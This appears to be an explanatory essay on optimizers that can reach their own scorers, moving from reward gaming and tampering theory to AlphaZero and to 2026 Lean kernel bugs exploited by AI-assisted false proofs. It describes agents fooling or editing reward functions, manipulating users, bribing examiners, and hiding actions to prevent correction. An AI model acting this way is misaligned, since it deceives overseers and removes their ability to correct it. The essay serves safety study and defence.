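# Optimizers that can influence their own evaluation

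## The question and the terms it needs

An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever gets a high score, or that developers train to get one. Examples include Go and chess programs, programs that look for mathematical proofs, software that picks a viewer's next video, and chatbots trained on people's ratings. The scorer is whatever assigns the score, which may be a rule in a program, a learned model, a suite of tests or a person. The specification is the written or coded statement of what counts as success. It is exact if the best score always goes to what the designers wanted, and flawed otherwise.

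Researchers have set very strong optimizers to work on exact goals without disaster. Programs have beaten the best human players at Go and chess, sometimes with moves that went against what those players had learned. Other systems, many of them far weaker, have gone wrong in ways that surprised their builders. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, including both discoveries and exploits, and attributes both to the same process of optimization. If so, the strength of the optimizer cannot by itself explain why some goals turned out well.

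One explanation is that those goals were easy to state. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) applies this explanation to Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016, startling Go experts. The specification was right, so the designers were glad to have a solution that nobody had foreseen. Most of what people want from machines is harder to write down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. The worry about misstating goals is old. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces it to King Midas and to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine if they cannot interfere with it afterwards.

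The other explanation is that a Go program has no access to the rule that decides who won. It can only place stones, and no arrangement of stones changes that rule. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the specification. This assumption holds in a sandboxed simulator, which is sealed off from everything around it, but fails in the real world, where a specification always exists physically, as a function on a computer or preferences in somebody's head.

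Success at Go fits both explanations equally well, because the goal was easy to state and the optimizer had no access to the scorer. Which explanation is right matters in practice. Better specifications should be enough if the outcome depends on how well the goal is stated, but if it depends on access, even a perfect specification will fail as soon as the optimizer can influence whatever applies it.

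### Learning from a score

Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, often a set of probabilities for the actions available in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, which in the simplest case is R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the last step of the game or task. An agent may therefore accept a low reward now to get higher ones later. In chess, the natural scheme gives a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

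The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives advice on both the goal and the access. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This second point is a rule for drawing a boundary in a mathematical model. Whether a real machine can change its own reward depends on how people have built it and what they have connected it to.

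### Outside the game and inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the boundary with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. Because he is not in the game, he can look for the presses that bring the most reward without having to think about himself. Emmy has no controller and is part of the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her actions can change how she works.

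Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. They are interested in the theory of rational choice, and most of the problems they find for Emmy concern how she can model a world bigger than her own mind or reason about actions she already knows she will not take. The only difference that matters here is that Emmy's score comes from somewhere in her own surroundings, whereas Alexei's button presses cannot reach the source of his.

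Whether a setting belongs on Alexei's side or Emmy's depends on the actions available to the optimizer, not on whether the setting is a game. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field's practical problems, points out that even a board game's score has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with it there. A closed domain is a setting in which none of the available actions reaches the scorer, whereas in an open-world setting the scorer is part of the world the optimizer acts on. The same game of chess is closed if the player can only move pieces, but open-world if the player can also run commands on the computer that keeps the board.

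An optimizer's reach also varies in degree. In *REALab*, a paper on simulated worlds without a protected reward channel, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note that robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically apart from the machines that calculate its reward, and they accept that such isolation, done carefully, can sometimes be enough. They expect it to get harder as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent finds more ways to influence its feedback and more readily recognizes when doing so would benefit it. A broad action, such as an instruction to a capable subordinate program, can also achieve in one step what would otherwise take a long and improbable sequence of small actions.

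### Gaming, fooling and tampering

There are several ways an optimizer can get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. People often call all of them reward hacking, but three of them need separate names.

Specification gaming is getting a high score in a way that the scoring rule allows but the designers did not want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead, so the scorer correctly measured a raised bottom face and gave the reward even though the blocks were not stacked.

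Fooling the scorer means giving an unchanged scorer an input that it misjudges by its own rule. Another example from Krakovna and colleagues is a simulated hand that had to grasp an object while a person judged its attempts on video. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. The person was looking for a grasp, which was the right thing to look for, and saw one that was not there. (Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" broadly enough to cover this case as well.)

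Tampering is changing the scorer, its records, its training data or its judges to raise the score. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game. An agent could in principle use the bug to redefine its own score. The example also shows that a domain can look closed and still give an agent access to the code that runs it.

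A brief description is not always enough to tell fooling from tampering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. The robot has fooled the sensor if the sensor is working as its makers intended, but has tampered with it if the robot has bent it out of position.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives a careful classification of tampering. In slightly simplified notation, it writes the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. An agent that does its job earns reward by changing S. In reward function tampering, the agent changes Θ, for instance by hacking the program that computes the reward. Feedback tampering can arise when a user keeps correcting a learned reward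 function as the agent works. The agent influences Θ by preventing the user from making corrections or by manipulating the user into making favourable ones. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function and its training alone and interferes with what the function observes. The paper's example is an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera.

Input tampering falls between two of the terms above, and Everitt and Hutter describe it as a kind of gaming in which false input deceives the reward function. A workable way to separate tampering from fooling is by whether the optimizer interferes with the equipment. Fixing a picture to the lens or editing a log file alters the records the scorer relies on, so it is tampering. The hovering hand is a case of fooling because it changed only the scene in front of a camera that was still working normally.

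In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) deliberately set such distinctions aside. They treat a badly written reward, a faulty sensor and a hijacked reward signal as a single problem, in which the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward in some states. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell from the reward alone that the shower reward is false while the reward for baking cakes is genuine. They prove a general version of this result. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case loss at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

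That is a good argument that gaming and tampering can look the same to the learner, but designers still need different fixes for them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* treats gaming as something a better reward model could fix in principle, although whether this works in practice is "arguably one of the biggest open questions". Improving the reward function helps much less against an agent that can replace it, because, as Everitt and Hutter point out, the original function can't penalize anything once it has been replaced.

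### Four routes to the scorer

A scorer is within reach when the optimizer's actions can change how the scorer works, what information it gets, what it learns from, or who does the judging. The literature includes hypothetical examples of each of these four routes of influence.

The most direct way for an optimizer to influence its evaluation is to change the scoring process. Kumar and colleagues imagine a trading firm whose AI subtly changes the function that computes net profit. Selling everything would expose the error, but regular selling is expensive, so the firm loses a great deal before it notices. An optimizer can also act less directly, by influencing the records used to score it. An AI that manages an economy might influence survey methods or accounting practices so that reported unemployment falls and measured output rises without the economy improving.

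If the scorer is a model that learns, the optimizer can also influence its data. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that stops a user from giving feedback, so it can keep exploiting a mistake that the feedback would have corrected. When people do the judging, the optimizer can influence them too. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up.

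Everitt and Hutter's three types match the first three routes fairly well. They classify manipulating users as feedback tampering because the user's main role in their setting is to train a reward function. Persuasion should be a separate route because a person can also score the system directly, with no learned model in between. It is also the hardest route to close, because a system whose job is to talk to people cannot do that job without affecting them. For a traffic system, Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between giving drivers useful directions and nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

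### The grid

A specification can be exact or flawed, and the scorer can be within the optimizer's reach or out of it. These vary separately, which gives four combinations, and chess could illustrate all of them. A program that can only move pieces has its scorer out of reach, whether it is rewarded for winning (an exact specification) or for capturing material (a flawed one). If the same program can also edit the file that holds the board, the scorer is within reach under either reward.

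| Specification | Scorer | Prediction if the stated goal decides | Prediction if access decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Out of reach | The intended result | The intended result |
| Flawed | Out of reach | Gaming or fooling | No tampering; any gaming or fooling does its harm inside the domain |
| Exact | Within reach | The intended result | Tampering, once the optimizer is able to find a way |
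| Flawed | Within reach | Gaming or fooling, until designers repair the specification | Tampering as well, which a repaired specification does not stop |

A specification counts as exact here if, when the scorer works as designed, the best score always goes to what the designers wanted. Without the condition about the scorer, the grid could not separate exactness from access, because a scorer the optimizer can reach can always end up giving tampering the top score. Kumar and colleagues make the same distinction. They concede that a list of economic indicators would be a poor goal for an AI managing an economy, but add that tampering could defeat the goal even if the list captured exactly what people wanted.

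The two explanations differ most when the goal is specified exactly and the optimizer can influence its scorer. Successes in closed domains with exact goals don't favour either explanation. Failures in closed domains with flawed goals do show that access is not the whole explanation, since the Lego robot went wrong without tampering with its scorer. Someone who favours the access explanation can accept this and argue more narrowly that an optimizer confined to a closed domain may produce a useless answer, which its designers can discard, but that serious harm requires the ability to act outside the domain.

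Exactness is also more demanding than it sounds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in for the true reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. A policy's expected total is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. When two rewards differ, some change of policy nearly always raises one total and lowers the other. If designers allow every policy, including those that choose among actions at random, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks policies the same way as the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

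An exact specification, as defined above, has to be right only about the best result. A stand-in can meet that standard and still be hackable before the optimizer reaches that result. Even the goal explanation therefore covers only an optimizer that reaches the best result, and a half-trained one may still improve its score by doing worse at the intended task.

### What training teaches

Both explanations may be wrong to assume that an optimizer will pursue the score by whatever means it has. Reward is a number that developers use to change a policy during training, and the resulting policy need not aim at that number. The third possibility is that a system's behavior depends on what training has taught it to want, where "want" is shorthand for the outcomes its choices tend to bring about.

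Some evidence for this comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used simulated worlds in which movable objects store the agent's feedback. An agent that learned from reward went straight to those objects and carried them around. Another agent, which learned by imitating a demonstrator, had the same access to its feedback but left it alone. These are qualitative observations on one simple task, and an agent might leave its feedback alone only because it is incapable of tampering with it, but access was not sufficient for tampering here.

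Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search over a rich enough range of possibilities may find a system that is itself an optimizer, with a different goal from the search's and a reason to appear to share the search's goal. An exact specification and a protected scorer would not rule this out. If this explanation is right, then in the cell where the other explanations disagree, systems with equal access to their scorers should behave differently depending on how developers trained them.

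Real and imagined cases occupy all four cells of the grid. Go and chess programs have exact specifications and scorers out of reach. So does computer-checked proof, if the checker is sound. An error in the checker makes the coded specification flawed, but the scorer remains out of reach. The boat-racing game CoastRunners and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, are cases of flawed scores in closed settings.

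The disputed cell, where the goal is exact and the scorer is within reach, includes language models that can access the chess program they are playing against, small simulated worlds in which an agent can alter its own reward, and a thought experiment about a reward button. Models that can access the code that grades them also belong there if the tests are good. OpenAI's cybersecurity test of July 2026 is harder to classify. The scorer was within reach, but a test that rewards a correct answer however the agent obtained it already has a flawed specification. Chat models that learn from users' approval, and recommender systems that shape the tastes and data behind their own scores, have both flawed specifications and scorers within reach. These cases are the closest to ordinary life. Both explanations predict trouble for them, so they will be most useful for showing what kind of trouble occurs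 and whether a better specification would end it.

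## Go and chess programs that cannot touch the score

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its goal was exact, and its moves could not affect how the rules scored a game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules of each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). After nine hours of training, it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the other 72.

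According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, AlphaZero was the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, changing little besides the rules. They could replace one exact goal with another and still get superhuman play.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The other is v, an estimate of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine these outputs. They start out random, so the program plays randomly at first.

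Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations. During training it ran 800 simulations per search. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability in p, that have led to high values of v, and that the search has seldom tried. If the line reaches the end of the game, the program scores it by the rules. Otherwise it uses v for the position reached. By the end of the search, most of the visits have gone to the most promising moves, and each move's share of them becomes its probability in a new list, π. The program picks its move from π, which is usually a better guide than p because it draws on the search.

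In self-play the program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game now has a π from the search and a z from the final result, and training adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how far the predicted result is from the actual one. If the network predicts v = 0.6 and the player wins, the term is 0.16. If the player loses, it is 2.56, and training lowers v for similar positions.

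The term −π·log p compares the network's initial move probabilities, p, with the probabilities the search produced, π. It expands to −(π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …), with one product for each move, and for a given π it is smallest when p equals π. If the search gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network had predicted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the term would be about 0.89, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 as p approached π. The network learns to predict immediately what took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from a better prediction.

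The term c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a constant c. It does not depend on who wins the game. It discourages large parameters, which helps keep the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

AlphaZero therefore learns what counts as success only from the rules, through z and any finished games that the search reaches. It gets no reward for capturing pieces, as Sutton and Barto advise. The scoring differed from real chess in one small way, because Silver and colleagues stopped very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws. A losing player could in principle gain by stalling, which would be specification gaming, but a win still earned the top score.

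### Why more search does not lead to tampering

AlphaZero's network can represent 4,672 chess moves, which combine the 64 squares a piece can leave with 73 ways of moving it. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. In Go it has 362 options, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. No option in either game edits a file or runs a command.

Even with unlimited search, the program would compare every sequence of legal moves by applying the same scoring rule, r, to each final position. Since r is not part of any position, no sequence of moves changes it. More search can find a better sequence, but it cannot make new actions available, so the best possible result is a position that r already counts as a win. In the notation R(S; Θ) that Everitt and Hutter use for reward tampering, AlphaZero's moves change the state S but never the settings Θ.

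The limited measurements are consistent with the idea that more optimization produces better chess when a program cannot alter its score. Silver and colleagues varied the thinking time per move and found that AlphaZero played better with more time, and that it improved more than Stockfish did.

AlphaZero influences some of its training data, since it learns from games it has played itself. This doesn't let it change how games are scored, because the scorer doesn't learn from them. Errors in v, a learned estimate, can also mislead the search. Silver and colleagues point out that their search averages over many estimates, so errors tend to cancel, whereas the search in conventional chess programs passes the largest errors up to the final decision. If a bad estimate still leads the program into a lost position, the game counts as a loss under the rules and training corrects v.

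That correction is incomplete, because strong Go programs still lose to some very odd strategies. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders. The rules scored the losses correctly and the opponents only placed stones, so this is a failure of neither specification nor access. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences and found that newly trained opponents could get past all of them. KataGo's list of updates includes stronger networks from March and April 2026 but no fix.

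The argument that these programs cannot tamper with their score also depends on the game giving them no way around its rules, such as a bug like the one in Super Mario or a command line like the ones researchers have since given to language models.

### What the success is evidence for

An optimist can take AlphaZero's success as a sign that a well-stated goal is enough, and that the remaining work is to define other goals as precisely as the rules of chess define winning.

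In a 2025 discussion of a post by Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motivations, one reader argued that AlphaZero and similar programs had succeeded in domains where reward hacking was hardly a concern. The reader's reason was that it is easy to build games that a player cannot hack, so developers could add self-play and huge amounts of data without the score losing its meaning. The reader thought the same was largely true of mathematics, but not of programming.

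AlphaZero's success in a closed game fits both explanations, so it is not evidence for the optimist's view, though the reply does not prove that access to the score is what matters.

Byrnes was not convinced by the reader's account. He pointed out that people also learn by a kind of reinforcement, in the real world and with fairly modest computing power. He thought the game programs succeeded because games do not require a learning algorithm that can carry out long plans in an open-ended environment and get them right the first time. He believed nobody had yet invented such an algorithm. If he is right, AlphaZero differs from the agents people worry about in its abilities as well as in its goal and its access, so its success is even weaker evidence about them.

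### Rewards from the open world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton propose a way to extend this kind of learning beyond games. They acknowledge that earlier agents did not get from "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" to an open-ended world with many ill-defined rewards. Games differ from that world in both their closed setting and their precise goal, and the proposal mostly concerns the goal.

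Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions. Today an expert may judge a health assistant's advice before anyone has tried it. They object that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. A user's report of whether a cake tasted good also counts as grounded, because the user has eaten it.

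No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so the reward must be adjustable. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number. A user who asks to get fitter would get a reward built from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then fine-tune the network, perhaps changing how much each signal counts. They describe this as two-level optimization, in which user feedback is the overall goal and the measured signals are the agent's moment-to-moment goal. If an agent began making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They accept that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

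AlphaZero's scoring rule is fixed and outside the game. In this proposal, the sensors, the feedback and the user are all part of the world the agent acts on. The feedback is meant to change the reward function, so Θ, in Everitt and Hutter's notation, is adjustable.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, responds by listing ways to earn such rewards. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and step count could force the user to exercise endlessly, or take the step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent meant to teach Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner, and one rewarded for positive feedback could force people to give it.

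Byrnes calls all of these specification gaming, but they do not all have the same cause. The forced exercise comes from a fault in the goal, since the steps are real but the reward omits the user's freedom. The bribed examiner comes from the candidate's access to the examiner. A better exam would not fix this, because the examiner could still report a false mark even if the exam measured Spanish perfectly for every honest candidate.

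He does not think the second level of optimization helps. If the system chooses among rewards built from 100 measurements, and every one of those rewards would make a powerful agent dangerous, then choosing cleverly among them offers no protection. He admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it. His argument rests on hypothetical examples, which cannot show that every combination of measurements is dangerous. But Silver and Sutton do not give an example of a reward that would be safe under very strong optimization, so the proposal's safety depends heavily on whether people can correct a bad reward in time.

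Byrnes expects that, for a while, developers who dislike what an agent does will be able to switch it off, change the reward and try again. AlphaZero's developers could always do this, because no chess move prevents a programmer from retraining the program. But user feedback could fail when the reward most needs changing, because an agent that plans well in the real world could anticipate the correction and try to prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing until nobody can easily stop it.

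Byrnes also describes a problem that would remain even if the reward were right. Agents of this kind often judge a plan with a learned value function, the counterpart of AlphaZero's v, before any reward arrives. This function can be wrong about unfamiliar plans, much as KataGo misjudges unfamiliar positions. KataGo can learn from a lost game, but if an agent wrongly favours a plan to edit its own reward function, a later correction may come too late. A learned value function can also reject a plan that would be rewarded. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. They could manipulate their own reward but choose not to, so whether an agent does so can depend on what it has learned to value as well as on what it can access.

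### What a board game leaves out

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, provide a general way to ask what we can learn from AlphaZero. They ask what a model must include before it can help anyone evaluate the argument for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument is that people will specify their values imperfectly, that an agent with a flawed goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, that people depend on those surroundings to survive, and that restrictions will not contain a sufficiently powerful agent.

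Each step of the argument gives a condition, and they add a general requirement that the model be a serious attempt to represent the thing it is about. Chess does badly on most of them:

| What the model needs | How chess compares |
|---|---|
| A reasonable likeness to the thing under study | Good for the game of chess, poor for a war between medieval kingdoms |
| Things people care about that are not basic labels in the model | The rules define a win directly |
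| An agent that can change or dismantle almost anything | Pieces move and leave the board, but the board and rules stay as they are |
| Outcomes that represent human extinction | None |
| At least one of: others who respond flexibly, self-copying, restrictions that exist inside the environment, or effects the designers did not know about | An opponent responds, but the restrictions on the player lie outside the board |

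They make the comparison with war themselves, and the other verdicts come from applying their conditions to the game. Two of the gaps correspond to the two explanations of AlphaZero's success. Chess avoids the difficulty of specifying what people value because its rules define winning directly. It also avoids the difficulty of protecting the restrictions, because they lie outside the board and no move can change them. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this second difficulty with a robot that is told to stay inside a chalk circle but can rub out the chalk.

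AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can pursue an exact goal far better than humans can. It provides no evidence about what the same amount of optimization would do with a wider range of actions, because AlphaZero never had that range.

A model that met all the conditions would be hard to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues would also like experts to be able to find strategies in the model and prove them nearly optimal. This is possible for some versions of poker but not for the real world, and each condition they add makes it harder. They conclude that extinction risk from AI, if it is real, might be invisible to current scientific methods. Whether an optimizer will tamper with a scorer it can reach is a much narrower question, and researchers can begin studying it in a simulated world of a few squares, provided the agent can change its own reward there.

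## Computer-checked proof, and errors in the checker

Programs that search for formal proofs have a goal as exact as winning at Go, but they have a much wider range of actions than AlphaZero, which could only choose among legal moves. They write computer code, and checking a proof usually means running that code.

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that there are too many steps for people to check by hand, so mathematicians use software called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

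### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A type is a kind of object. For example, 7 has the type "whole number". A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", an author supplies a function that takes a pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). Lean checks that the swapped pair has the right type by confirming that b is a proof of B and a is a proof of A. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, but each check is mechanical.

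Lean's front end usually builds these objects from a shorter text that the author writes. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects each finished object. The front end does not have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any bad object the front end builds. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, so a reader can find it by listing the axioms behind a theorem. A complete proof normally needs only Lean's three standard axioms.

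A correct kernel accepts only valid proofs, which makes it the most exact scorer now used with very strong optimizers. But a single error can ruin it. A contradiction implies every statement, so a kernel that accepts a proof of one contradiction will accept a proof of any statement.

### What strong provers have achieved

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, so the new part was the checking. For comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and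 500,000 lines.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a new mathematical result, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Quanta reports that 10,000 agents worked on it. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, held back one of his own results because its Lean check had not finished.

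Heavy optimization against this scorer has therefore produced real theorems. As with AlphaZero, this result fits both explanations, because the goal was exact and careful checking kept the kernel out of the provers' reach.

The Fermat project's agents worked on a platform that marked a theorem "Proved" after checking it against only the statements it directly relied on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that this did not check the whole proof, so the team rebuilt everything as a single project, confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms, and ran two outside checking tools. Agents also reviewed one another's intermediate statements and found several that were false. One false lemma got past a reviewer before another agent found a counterexample. If the kernel is sound, such mistakes waste time but cannot produce a false theorem, because no proof of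 a false lemma would pass.

### Two errors in July 2026

Lean files can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean builds a proof. Mathematicians use them to add notation and automate routine steps. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that metaprograms can also do anything else a program can do on the computer running them. A prover that writes Lean files may therefore be able to interfere with the checker, depending on where the checker runs.

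On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed an error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious metaprogram could use the error to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Code running there already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The error did not affect people who used the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, which runs the kernel separately.

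The next error was discovered through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with AI assistance. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the error could be exploited even when the kernel ran separately.

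Exploiting Hulin's error required running code in the kernel's own process, where code can alter the memory the kernel uses. The error tricked the kernel without altering it, but anyone able to exploit it could also have tampered with the kernel. The Collatz proof did not need that access. It fooled the scorer, because an unaltered kernel in a separate process could read and accept it, although Lean's logic should have ruled it out. De Moura describes the error that let the proof through as a mistake in the program, not in the underlying theory.

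Running the kernel separately protects it from tampering but does not correct its mistakes. A prover that can only submit a file may still find one that the kernel wrongly accepts, and the remedy is to repair the kernel. The harm from the Collatz error, like that from the Lego robot's trick, stayed within the domain, since the error produced a false theorem that mathematicians could discard.

People working with AI exposed both errors, so neither case shows what a prover would do when working unsupervised with a faulty checker. The cases suggest, though, that such errors are becoming easier to find. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, proposed that strong new models explained why the Collatz error surfaced so soon after someone reported an unrelated error in another checker.

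### Separate and independent checking

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. The strongest check it describes for these proofs is a tool called comparator.

To use comparator, a person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof object as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on that data and compares the theorem proved with the trusted statement. Hostile code can run while Lean builds the proof, but it should not be able to reach the kernel that runs the final check. The comparison also catches a prover that has replaced the theorem with an easier one. Users still have to trust the sandbox, comparator's own code, the kernel and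 the person who wrote the statement.

A second, independently written checker guards against errors in the kernel. Lean's main outside checker, nanoda, is written in a different programming language. It did not have the Collatz error, but a week-old version accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated error that someone had recently reported. The disproof exploited both errors. Ramana Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

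In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to question the whole approach. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Some other proof assistants start from a few basic principles and construct features such as recursive functions outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot introduce a contradiction. This takes more work but leaves less code that has to be correct.

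Later results support keeping a second checker, though they don't address the complaint about the kernel's size. On August 1, de Moura reported that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three other ways to prove a contradiction, which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda caught the exploits based on one and was unaffected by another, but it accepted the false proof based on the third.

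Two checkers protect well against accidental mistakes, because two different programs will rarely go wrong on the same ordinary proof. They protect less well against an optimizer that can search for an invalid proof both will accept. The checkers may also share errors. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz error because that part of it was adapted from the official kernel.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, including one called con-leche that has a proof of its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, provided the set theory it assumes is consistent. The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, or the supporting software it runs on. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to produce a version in another programming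 language, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both versions.

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, so AI has helped build a checker for AI-written proofs. Running the finished checker in a sandbox would not reveal a fault introduced during its development. The consistency proof helps guard against such faults, but the official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche still depends partly on the official kernel.

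### False statements planted in training

These safeguards matter most when developers train a prover on the checker's verdicts. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, points out that several provers receive their reward directly from a proof checker. With enough exploration, a prover may find an error in the checker. Training will then reinforce exploiting the error, while the developers see only a rising number of proved theorems.

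The setup used to check proofs from DeepSeek's Prover V2 had already accepted one with an unfinished step. Jason Rute, another participant, blamed the setup for relying too much on Lean's front end. He added that the model might have treated the step as legitimate reasoning. Training can reward an exploit whether or not the model has anything like an intention to cheat.

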